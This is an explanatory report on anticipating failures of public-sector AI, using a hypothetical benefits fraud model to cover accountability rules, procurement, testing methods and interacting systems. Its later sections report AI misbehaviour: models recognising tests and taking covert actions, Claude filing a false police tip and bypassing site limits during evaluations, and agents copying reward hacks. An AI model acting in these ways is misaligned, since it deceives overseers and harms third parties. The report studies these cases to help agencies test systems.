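The Act's bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the duties for high-risk uses such as public benefits from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless someone significantly changes the design sooner. An agency should check which date applies to its system, but it has no reason to wait before describing its payment process, which would take an afternoon.

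### The gaps compared

A benefits agency could comply with most of these rules and still miss the failure. The supplier would test the model, an overseer would confirm that the agency had a process, and somebody would complete an assessment of the AI. But these checks would not cover the payment rule, which is in another manual because it existed before the AI system and is not part of it.

The simplest remedy is to make the owner responsible for every step from the model's output to its effect on a claimant, including any older rules along the way. No government would need a new law to do this. An agency head in the United States could assign this responsibility when choosing the official at the "lowest appropriate level", and a Canadian department could add it to the programme official's job description.

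| Rules | Who must search | Who reviews | Who signs | Who can exempt | What the fraud model leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | An official at the "lowest appropriate level", ideally the programme official | Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system | The official who accepts the risk | Chief AI officer | The payment rule, if the official looks only at the AI |
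| UK Ministry of Defence | Project teams and local risk owners | Specialists; senior officers check the process | Local risk owner, or a minister for contentious uses | The 2025 report names nobody | Connecting the project team's work with the payment office's |
| UK civil departments | The team, under guidance | The department decides | Usually the senior responsible owner | Departments have discretion over most guidance | A named searcher, especially after the project ends |
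| Canada | Senior official in charge of the programme | An outside expert, from Level II | Head of department at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | Departments have no general waiver | The payment system, if it is too old for the directive |
| Australia | Accountable use case owner | A board or senior executive, for high-risk uses | An approving official in the agency | The agency judges which uses meet the threshold | Power over payments, if the owner is a technology manager |
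| EU AI Act | Provider for the system, public body for its effects on rights | Mostly the provider itself, for benefits systems | Provider declares that the system complies | National authorities, in exceptional cases | A named person in the agency, and any assessment if the supplier decides the model isn't high-risk |

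## Looking for failures before a system is used

If the benefits agency makes the programme official the owner of the fraud model, the official still has to find the problem with the seasonal workers. The official knows a lot about benefits and almost nothing about the model, so they should start by asking the supplier, preferably before the agency signs the contract, because the supplier has less reason to help afterwards.

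### Getting information from the supplier

The owner should ask the supplier which failures it has already seen and what data it used to train the model. If another customer has complained that the model wrongly flags people with several employers, the owner can check for the same problem in an afternoon. The owner also needs enough access to test the model, and needs to be told before the supplier changes it.

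*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the director of the US Office of Management and Budget, sets out what federal agencies must put in AI contracts. Agencies must test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable", and the contract must let them keep evaluating the AI regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, they must use their own data, which should closely resemble what the AI will handle in use and should not be accessible to the vendor. The vendor must give agencies the access and time they need for these evaluations.

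These terms are good because a vendor that has seen the test claims could train its model to do well on them. The contract must also describe the vendor's own tests and let the agency share the results internally. Vought doesn't require the contract to allow sharing with other agencies, so the next buyer may have to discover the same failure for itself.

The terms on updates are weaker, because an agency could leave them all out and still comply. Vought encourages agencies to require each new version to meet performance standards before launch, or to require the vendor to return to the old version if it doesn't. He also encourages them to consider asking for notice of new features.

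Vought also wants a team of officials to draw up a first list of risks before the agency buys anything. The suggested members include experts in law, privacy, civil rights, budgets and data, but nobody from the office that pays claimants. An agency can add people to the team, and the benefits agency should add someone from that office.

### The GSA clause

In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) turned some of these ideas into a standard contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on October 19, ahead of a formal rulemaking. Contractors must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the AI's outputs materially more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens its safeguards. The government may run automated assessments of the AI and suspend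 its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

Seven days is reasonable for an office chatbot but slow for a fraud model. The benefits agency's model flags about 870 claims a week, and under the old payment rule each flag stops a claimant's payment. The owner would do better to insist on notice before a change, with time to test the new version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, describes the GSA clause as combining notice of a change with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. That combination is worth copying because notice is of little use to an owner who can't test the new version.

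The clause probably wouldn't apply to the fraud model anyway. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final version covers large language models and products in which they are a material feature, such as chatbots and some document tools. A model that only scores claims is a different kind of AI. The benefits agency would have to write similar terms into its own contract.

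Contractors had objected to the June draft. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, pointed out that most of its members build on or use other companies' language models, so they can't force the developers to disclose as much as the draft required. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, welcomed several revisions but said the duties for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were unworkable. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious complaints.

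CGP's objection is a real difficulty for anyone trying to foresee failures, because the agency may buy from an integrator that has never seen the training data and has no right to ask for it. A clause that punishes the integrator for staying silent can't make it disclose what it doesn't know. Before signing, the agency should find out what the integrator can obtain from the developer, and treat everything else as untested.

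GSA gave way on several points. Its requirements now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and prime contractors must use "best efforts" to vet them. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a significant improvement. Much of the relief was political, because GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which come from an executive order. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to those principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was hard to object to the government testing for bias, but she didn't know what the clause meant by "unsolicited ideological content". The government may test for that too, and suppliers can't look for it themselves without a definition.

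### What happened in 13 purchases

For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. It read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five had trouble finding experts, protecting data rights, buying quickly enough, defining what they wanted, testing it and understanding what it would cost.

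Some of these problems arose because agencies were in a hurry. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a tool to help communities write plans for natural disasters. Officials couldn't meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one, which limited the terms they could add and meant they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The Defense Department also wanted Maven, which finds potential targets in images, quickly. It initially funded the programme without clear requirements, and then couldn't hold vendors to what they were supposed to deliver.

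The purchase most like the fraud model was a system that helps the Department of Veterans Affairs assess benefit claims. Officials there struggled to decide how to compare vendors because they had too few technical experts. An agency in that position will find it hard to write a good test into a contract.

Maven's officials gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts, and GSA ran a set of tests on leading language models for its own chatbot service. But officials at the standards agency NIST told the auditors that no well-defined tests suit every AI service, so each buyer has to work out much of its testing for itself.

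None of the four agencies required staff to record what they learned. Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting suicidal thoughts in survey responses without documenting the lessons, although it has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. GAO recommended that the agencies start collecting lessons systematically, and all four agreed.

GAO didn't choose the 13 purchases to represent the whole government, so we can't tell from them how often contracts prevent testing. The contracts also predate M-25-22. They show why Vought's terms are needed, but it is too early to say whether agencies will use those terms well.

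### Testing without seeing the model

OMB's M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before launch in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If an agency can't see the source code, model or data, perhaps because the supplier treats its model as a trade secret, it must test from outside. It can send queries to the AI and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results.

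This would be enough to check how the model treats seasonal workers. The owner needs only a list of past claims and a record of which ones the model flags to compare seasonal workers with everyone else. An owner who had read all of the supplier's code might still not have thought to make that comparison.

Sending queries is better than handing over the agency's test claims, because Vought wants to keep the supplier from seeing them. Where there is no alternative, Vought lets suppliers do the testing if the agency watches closely and, where practicable, gets results detailed enough to reproduce. In that case, the owner should hold back some claims for a later test.

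Outside testing can show that the model flags irregular earnings as suspicious, but it can't show that investigators once looked hardest at people with such earnings. It also covers only the cases somebody thinks to try, so the owner needs a good list of cases.

### Listing what could go wrong

The quickest way to make such a list is a *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). People imagine that the project has already failed, and each writes down why. At the benefits agency, the owner might ask staff to imagine that it is a year after launch and the minister is apologising on television. A caseworker might write that reviews took six weeks, and a payments clerk might write that nobody told claimants why their money had stopped. Together, these answers nearly describe the problem with the seasonal workers.

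Klein cites a 1989 experiment in which imagining that an event had already happened made people 30% better at identifying reasons for it. The experimenters looked mainly at the number and kind of reasons people gave, so this is better evidence that the exercise produces ideas than that the ideas are right. The main advantage of a premortem may be that people who would hesitate to criticise the official's project can do so when the official has asked them to. But if the official invites only the data team, the premortem will produce a list of data problems.

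*Failure mode and effects analysis* is more systematic. Engineers have used it since the late 1940s, at first for military equipment. They list each part of a system and the ways it could fail, then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to set the failure's priority. For the fraud model, part of the result might look like this.

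| Part | Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Hard to detect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Sends monthly income as if it were annual | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |
| Model | Scores irregular earnings as suspicious | 5 | 8 | 7 | 280 |
| Caseworker's screen | Shows an old score after a claimant corrects the form | 4 | 4 | 6 | 96 |

The severity score for irregular earnings depends on what happens to a flagged claim. Someone who thinks a caseworker only rereads the claim might score it 2, for a priority of 112, while someone who knows about the payment rule might score it 8, for a priority of 448. Multiplying the scores is also crude, since a catastrophe that scores 10 for severity and 1 for likelihood gets the same priority as a constant nuisance with those scores reversed.

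A bigger weakness is that the method examines each part separately. Stopping payment on a claim under review isn't a failure of the payment system, because the agency set it up to do that. An engineer filling in a row for the payment software would list "fails to stop payment" but wouldn't list stopping payment as a possible failure.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) suits this problem better. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). It looks for harm that can occur even when every part works, and it has four steps:

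1. Decide which losses to prevent. For the agency, one would be that an honest claimant can't pay the rent because the benefit is late.
2. Draw who or what controls what. The model sends flags to the payment system, which withholds or releases money, and caseworkers can tell it to release the money.
3. For each action, ask when it would be dangerous. An action can cause harm if it happens, if it doesn't happen, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
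4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

The owner would reach the payment rule at the third step, by asking when withholding money would be dangerous. The obvious danger is withholding it from someone whose claim is correct. At the fourth step, the owner would return to the model and ask which kinds of honest claimant it might flag.

Asking about timing would also reveal a growing backlog. The agency's 100 caseworkers have to review 45,400 flagged claims a year. If each reviews two a day for 220 days, they will finish 44,000. After a year, 1,400 claims would be waiting, which is seven working days' work for the whole staff, and the queue would still be growing. Payments would therefore get later and later even if the model treated everyone equally, and nobody could discover this by testing the model.

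Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others did and many more. They helped develop the method. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, because someone has to go through it. STPA depends on how completely the owner draws the system. If the owner draws the model, the data and the caseworker but leaves out the payment system, the analysis will miss the failure too. It helps to start with the payment to the claimant and work backwards, asking what could stop it.

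A sensible owner of a system like the fraud model might spend an hour on a premortem and a few days on STPA. Failure mode and effects analysis is more useful for the software around the model, where parts break in ordinary ways.

### Testing on past claims

The simplest test is to run the model on last year's claims. It flags 16,000 wrong claims and 29,400 correct ones, so the agency would delay nearly two correct claims for every wrong one it finds.

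There are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, so flagging just 3% of the correct claims still produces a lot of false flags. This surprises people because 3% sounds like a small error. To make even half the flags right, the supplier would have to cut the 3% to about 1.6% without missing any more wrong claims.

The mix of test claims can hide how often a model's flags will be wrong in use. Suppose the supplier tests the model on 1,000 wrong claims and 1,000 correct ones. The model flags 800 of the wrong claims and 30 of the correct ones, so 96% of its flags are right. The supplier could honestly advertise that figure, but only 35% of the same model's flags would be right at the agency, where a much smaller share of claims are wrong. An owner given a figure like 96% should ask what share of the test claims were wrong.

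Past data can also be unreliable. The agency knows that a claim was wrong only if somebody checked it, and it usually records unchecked claims as correct. If the model flags one of those, the claim may contain an error that investigators missed. The best remedy is to have experienced staff recheck a random sample of old claims, including ones that nobody doubted at the time.

### Results by group

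An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If seasonal workers make 5% of the correct claims, the model can wrongly flag 12% of theirs and 2.5% of everyone else's and still flag about 3% overall, as the supplier promised.

The owner has to test enough claims from each group. A random sample of 600 correct claims would include about 30 from seasonal workers. If the model's true rate of flagging these claims were 12%, it would flag three or four of the 30 on average. But about one time in nine it would flag one or none, and the rate for seasonal workers would look like everyone else's. If the owner instead tested 400 correct claims from seasonal workers, the measured rate would usually be between 9% and 15%, clearly above 2.5%.

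It is harder to know which groups to compare. The law names some, such as people of different sexes or ethnic origins, and the owner's list of possible failures should suggest others. Amsterdam's team tested several groups and still missed parents. But an owner who compares 40 groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about two false alarms even if the model is fair. The owner should therefore check any suspicious gap again on fresh claims before telling the supplier to fix it.

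### How much a clean test proves

Some errors are so serious that even a few would be unacceptable, such as attaching one person's fraud score to another person's claim. Even if the owner tests 3,000 claims and finds no such error, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 claims a year.

If the true rate is 0.1%, each claim has a 99.9% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 3,000 are fine is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A test of 3,000 claims with no failures therefore rules out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the usual statistical standard, but doesn't rule out lower ones. Dividing three by the number of claims tested gives approximately this upper limit.

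| Claims tested without a severe error | Highest rate the test leaves open | Severe errors per 1,000,000 claims at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Tests are least able to rule out severe errors for small groups. For example, if a test of 3,000 claims includes only 30 from refugees and finds no severe errors, the error rate for refugees could still be nearly 10%. If refugees make 10,000 claims a year, that would mean about 950 severe errors a year.

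These figures are valid only if the test claims are a random sample of the claims the system will process. If the supplier picked tidy claims with no missing fields, the owner would learn little about how the system handles messy ones, however many were tested.

Few agencies can check 300,000 claims by hand. If an error would be severe and testing can't show that it is rare enough, the owner should change the procedure so that the error does less harm, for instance by continuing payments during a review.

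### Trying to make the model fail

In *adversarial testing*, people look for inputs that make a system go wrong. Security teams do this to anticipate attackers, but it is also good for finding unintended failures, since honest people submit unusual claims too.

The owner could take a claim from someone who earned $24,000 in equal monthly amounts and change it so that all the income came between May and September. If the score jumps, the model is reacting to the timing of the income. Testers could also try claims with two jobs at the same employer, a name change after a divorce, or a form filled in by someone with a poor grasp of the language. Caseworkers are good at inventing these cases because they have seen many odd but honest claims.

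Adversarial testing can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure will happen. A tester who finds ten bad results in an afternoon may have found ten versions of one problem that affects three people a year. Once testers have found a failure, the system's owner should check past claims to count how many it would have affected.

### Running silently beside staff

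Before launch, the agency can run the model on new claims and have the owner record its flags without anyone acting on them. In a month the model would score about 83,000 claims and flag roughly 3,800. Unlike a test on last year's data, this trial would also show whether the data arrive on time and in the right format.

The owner could then give caseworkers a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims without telling them which is which. If they knew, they might check the flagged claims more closely and find more wrong with them. Caseworkers would learn something from checking just a few flagged claims, because about a third of them are wrong. They would need to check many more unflagged claims. The model misses 4,000 wrong claims among the roughly 955,000 it doesn't flag, so a caseworker who checked 2,000 of those would find about eight wrong ones.

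The main advantage of a silent trial is that it hurts nobody. Amsterdam's final pilot, by contrast, exposed real applicants to needless investigations. OMB lets agencies run small, short pilots without all of its usual safeguards if the chief AI officer approves and people can opt out when possible. But a fraud check that people can opt out of wouldn't catch much fraud, so a silent trial should come before any live pilot.

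A silent trial doesn't stop anyone's payments, so it can also miss harms such as late rent. The trial would seem to go well, and the trouble would begin when the agency connected the model to the payment system. The owner should therefore add a column to the trial's spreadsheet to record which payments the system would have stopped, to whom and for how long.

### What tests miss

Even a thorough test shows only how a system behaves under the test's conditions. FEMA used a model, since retired, to assess damage to buildings from aerial images after disasters. Officials told GAO that the model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and that they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike the ones it was trained on. They gave the vendor their comments but didn't document them, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor by 12 months. Colleagues in another part of the country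 could have relied on the model without knowing about these problems.

The FEMA officials were able to foresee a failure from changed conditions because they knew where the training images came from, which is another reason to ask suppliers about data. An owner can also simulate some changes, for instance by testing the fraud model separately on claims from the last recession. Old data won't include a change with no precedent, such as the delivery company that pays its riders every evening.

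Tests on past data also can't show how a system's own decisions will change the data it learns from later. Suppose seasonal workers and other claimants both make mistakes in 2% of their claims, but caseworkers review 12% of seasonal workers' claims and 2.5% of other people's. Out of every 10,000 claims from each group, they will find 24 mistakes among the seasonal workers and five among the others. If the supplier retrains the model on these results and counts unreviewed claims as correct, seasonal workers will look almost five times as likely to make a mistake. The new model will then flag more of their claims, which will widen the gap further.

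Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) that something similar can happen when police use recorded crime to decide where to patrol. In their mathematical model, officers keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. They also showed that changing which data the system learns from can prevent the loop. The benefits agency could review a small random sample of all claims every month and have the supplier retrain the model only on those claims.

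### Models that recognise a test

Large language models can sometimes detect when someone is testing them. A model that scores claims from 30 columns of data won't do this, but if the agency later buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, the chatbot might.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a lot since then, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

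AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it treated the situation as a test, and more if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

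The researchers designed these tests to tempt models into misbehaving, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a benefits chatbot would mislead a claimant. The practical lesson for the owner is to make tests look like ordinary work. Real past questions, with personal details replaced by realistic ones, are better than invented claimants called Test User 1, and a silent trial on live questions is better still. The owner should also be suspicious if the chatbot does much better in formal tests than in the silent trial.

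### Do impact assessments predict failures?

Agencies record much of this work in an impact assessment. For high-impact AI, OMB requires the assessment to cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs and its potential effects on the public. Someone independent then reviews it. It would be useful to know how often these assessments predict later failures.

No published study seems to compare a large number of government assessments with later failures. The closest evidence is Allmendinger and colleagues' finding that 58% of AI providers had already warned investors of the kind of harm involved, which suggests that many failures are foreseeable in general terms. However, a company that warned of every possible harm would score 100%, and its warnings would be useless. A fair study would also count predicted failures that never happened.

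Amsterdam is a discouraging example because the pilot's results surprised everyone despite all the city's analysis. But the pilot was unusually thorough, so other cities may have made worse predictions without ever finding out.

Vague wording makes assessments hard to check. "The system may affect some groups more than others" is true of nearly any system. The owner of the fraud model could instead write that it will flag between 2% and 4% of seasonal workers' correct claims, that no correct claim will wait more than ten days for payment, and that the agency will suspend the model if either prediction is badly wrong. If many agencies did this, somebody could combine the results after a few years and find out which methods of looking for failures work.

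## Predicting how systems affect one another

An owner can test the fraud model for months and still not know how it and the agency's other systems will affect one another. The seasonal workers miss their rent because of two systems that each work properly, and a real agency has far more than two. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) warned US national security agencies that AI systems "each developed and tested in isolation" can behave in harmful and unexpected ways when they interact. An agency may combine systems in this way by accident, and the other system may belong to an ally or an adversary.

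Systems can affect each other in at least four ways. One can pass its errors to another, two can react to each other in a loop, and several can make the same mistakes because they share an underlying model. AI agents, which are models that plan and act with little human direction, can also copy each other's behaviour. The agency has to know which of its systems interact before it can look for these effects.

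### Finding the systems that meet

The Pentagon had 378 AI use cases in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They form 71,253 possible pairs and about 8.9 million groups of three. An analyst who spent an hour on each pair, working eight hours a day for 220 days a year, would need about 40 years.

Most of these systems do not interact. A tool that drafts job advertisements, for example, does not affect one that finds targets in images. If each system affected four others on average, the analyst would have only 756 pairs to examine, about 1% of the total, and could finish in about five months.

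To find that 1%, the agency can ask every owner the same questions:

- Where does the system get its data?
- Who or what uses its output?
- Which underlying model does it use, and which version?
- What else acts on the same people, money or staff?

The Pentagon would need 378 sets of answers, which is manageable. Horvitz and colleagues also recommend documenting the connections and dependencies within systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than 40 researchers, suggests "ecosystem graphs", which record how datasets, models and uses depend on one another.

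The map should also include software that uses no AI, such as the payment system.

The last question on the list is easy to neglect because systems can interfere with each other without exchanging any data. Suppose the benefits agency adds an identity checker that sends 10,000 claims a year to the same caseworkers, who already fall 1,400 reviews behind every year. The backlog would grow by 11,400 reviews a year, and clearing a year's backlog would take the whole staff 57 working days instead of seven. This could happen even if both systems passed every test their owners gave them.

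### Errors that travel

When one system's output becomes another's input, small errors can add up even if each step is roughly accurate. Suppose the benefits agency uses a language model to summarise phone calls with claimants. A fruit picker says that she works from May to September every year. The model summarises this as working part of the year, a second tool shortens that to "irregular employment", and the fraud model treats irregular employment as suspicious.

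Hammond and colleagues measured this kind of decay in a small experiment. They took 100 news articles from BuzzFeed and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions from each new version. It answered about 96% correctly at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

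GPT-3.5 is an old model, and asking it for jokes makes it more likely to drop facts, so the rates for a modern system that writes sober summaries should be much lower. But the average loss was only four or five percentage points per rewrite, so someone who compared each version with the previous one might have found every step tolerable. An owner should therefore compare the end of a chain with its beginning, for example by checking 50 finished decisions against recordings of the original phone calls.

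### Systems that belong to someone else

The other system may belong to an organisation the agency has never dealt with. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site for collecting tips. On July 18 the model filled in the site's tip form and indicated it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

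The tip seems to have done no harm. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. But they didn't know about it until Anthropic notified them on October 7, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, so a detective who had received it could have spent more than eleven weeks following it up.

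Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around tokens and fees that protected data, and using link shorteners to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

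Anthropic was in the best position to foresee the false tip. If a company tells a model to invent tasks on random web pages, the model will sooner or later fill in a form that somebody takes seriously. The police department wasn't using the model, so its own inventories and contracts would not have helped. It could still have asked what would happen if a machine filled in its form, and any agency with a public website can ask the same question.

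A claimant's own AI assistant might affect the benefits agency's fraud model. Suppose the claim form asks for monthly income, and the assistant divides a seasonal worker's annual earnings by twelve. The result doesn't match the wage records, so the fraud model flags the claim. If 2,000 seasonal workers use the same assistant, the agency will receive 2,000 claims with the same mistake and may suspect a fraud ring. The agency could find this problem before claimants do by having staff fill in the form with a few popular assistants.

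### Loops

A feedback loop forms when a system's output affects its own later input. The best-known example among automated systems is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Hammond and colleagues report that the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at that time the day before. Prices soon recovered most of their losses.

The two federal regulators of these markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint explanation that September. A mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so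 the fund's program sold faster.

Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute and the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders' programs then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, the fund's program sells 1,800, although no new buyers have arrived and each program is doing what its user asked.

CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, disputed the regulators' account, saying that the fund had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. Hammond and colleagues conclude from the later research that these traders' algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances but didn't cause it. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing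 large orders that he planned to cancel, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, so manipulation may have partly caused the crash.

Although regulators had detailed trading records, experts still disagreed years later about what had started the crash. An owner is unlikely to predict such an event in detail. But the exchange didn't need to know the cause of the crash to interrupt it. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

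A benefits agency could create a slower feedback loop. The fraud model flags a claim, the payment system stops the money, and the claimant applies for an emergency loan. The loan office shares its records with the fraud model, which counts emergency loans as a risk factor and flags the claimant's next claim. If every 100 wrong flags lead to 30 more, and those lead to nine more, the total will settle at about 143. If every 100 lead to 110 more, the number will keep growing until somebody intervenes.

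The owner could prevent this loop by excluding from the model's data any loans the agency caused. For loops that nobody has foreseen, Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses, or a return to earlier behaviour, when a system crosses set limits. If the agency normally sees about 870 flags a week, it might set the limit at 1,100. Pausing all payments would make things worse, so when flags exceed the limit, the payment system should keep paying flagged claimants until a person has looked into the surge.

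### Shared errors

Agencies often add a second check to make up for the weaknesses of the first. Suppose the benefits agency's existing model misses 4,000 of the 20,000 wrong claims, and the agency buys another fraud check that also misses 20%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the new check will miss 20% of those 4,000, so both will miss only 800. If they miss exactly the same claims, the new check will catch none of the 4,000, and the agency will have paid for nothing. Testing each check separately would give the same results in either case.

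Two products are more likely to make the same mistakes if their suppliers built them on the same model. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models, because the most capable models are expensive to develop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than if the organisations had made separate, less consistent judgments.

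Buying from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Overlapping training data is one possible reason. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

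Correlation makes a large difference to the second fraud check.

| Correlation between the two checks' misses | Wrong claims that escape both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 |
| 0.25 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 2,400 |
| 0.78 | 3,296 |
| 1 | 4,000 |

The 0.78 correlation is for forecast errors, so it may not apply to the claims that two fraud checks miss. The agency can measure the overlap by running both checks on 500 past claims that it knows were wrong. Both checks should miss about 20 of the same claims if their mistakes are independent, and about 100 if their mistakes are identical.

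A large overlap doesn't prove that the checks share a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than expected simply because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Suppose each check misses 5% of the easier half of the wrong claims and 35% of the harder half, or 20% overall. Even if the checks have nothing else in common, both will miss 1,250 claims instead of 800.

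The owner needs to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. If the checks share a model, the agency could look for a supplier that uses a different model. If the claims are hard to assess, the agency would do better with a different kind of evidence, such as a phone call to the employer.

An independent second check would also flag more correct claims. If it flags 3% of correct claims and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, the two together will flag 57,918 correct claims a year instead of 29,400. The agency would catch 3,200 more wrong claims but, under the payment rule, stop payment on 28,518 more correct ones.

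### Agents that copy each other

The fraud model only scores claims, but an agency might use AI agents to review them. Agents that work in teams can see each other's work and may learn bad habits from it. One such habit is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they learn this from each other.

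Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. It also received instructions not to cheat, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass.

Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of them cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat that the system had accepted.

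Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Early warnings from honest agents worked well. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, put one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings kept the share at 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

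Cheating was more persistent within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so restarting agents between tasks may reduce cheating.

These experiments used only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Most also used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so an owner can't assume that choosing a particular supplier solves the problem.

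Suppose the benefits agency has AI agents review its 45,400 flagged claims, and its software closes a claim once an agent has ticked every box. One agent ticks the boxes without reading the payslips, the software closes the claim, and the other agents see this in a shared log. If Vaid's rates applied here, which they may not, testing agents one at a time would suggest that about 3,200 claims a year would be closed with the payslips unread, but there could be 42,700 once the agents were in use.

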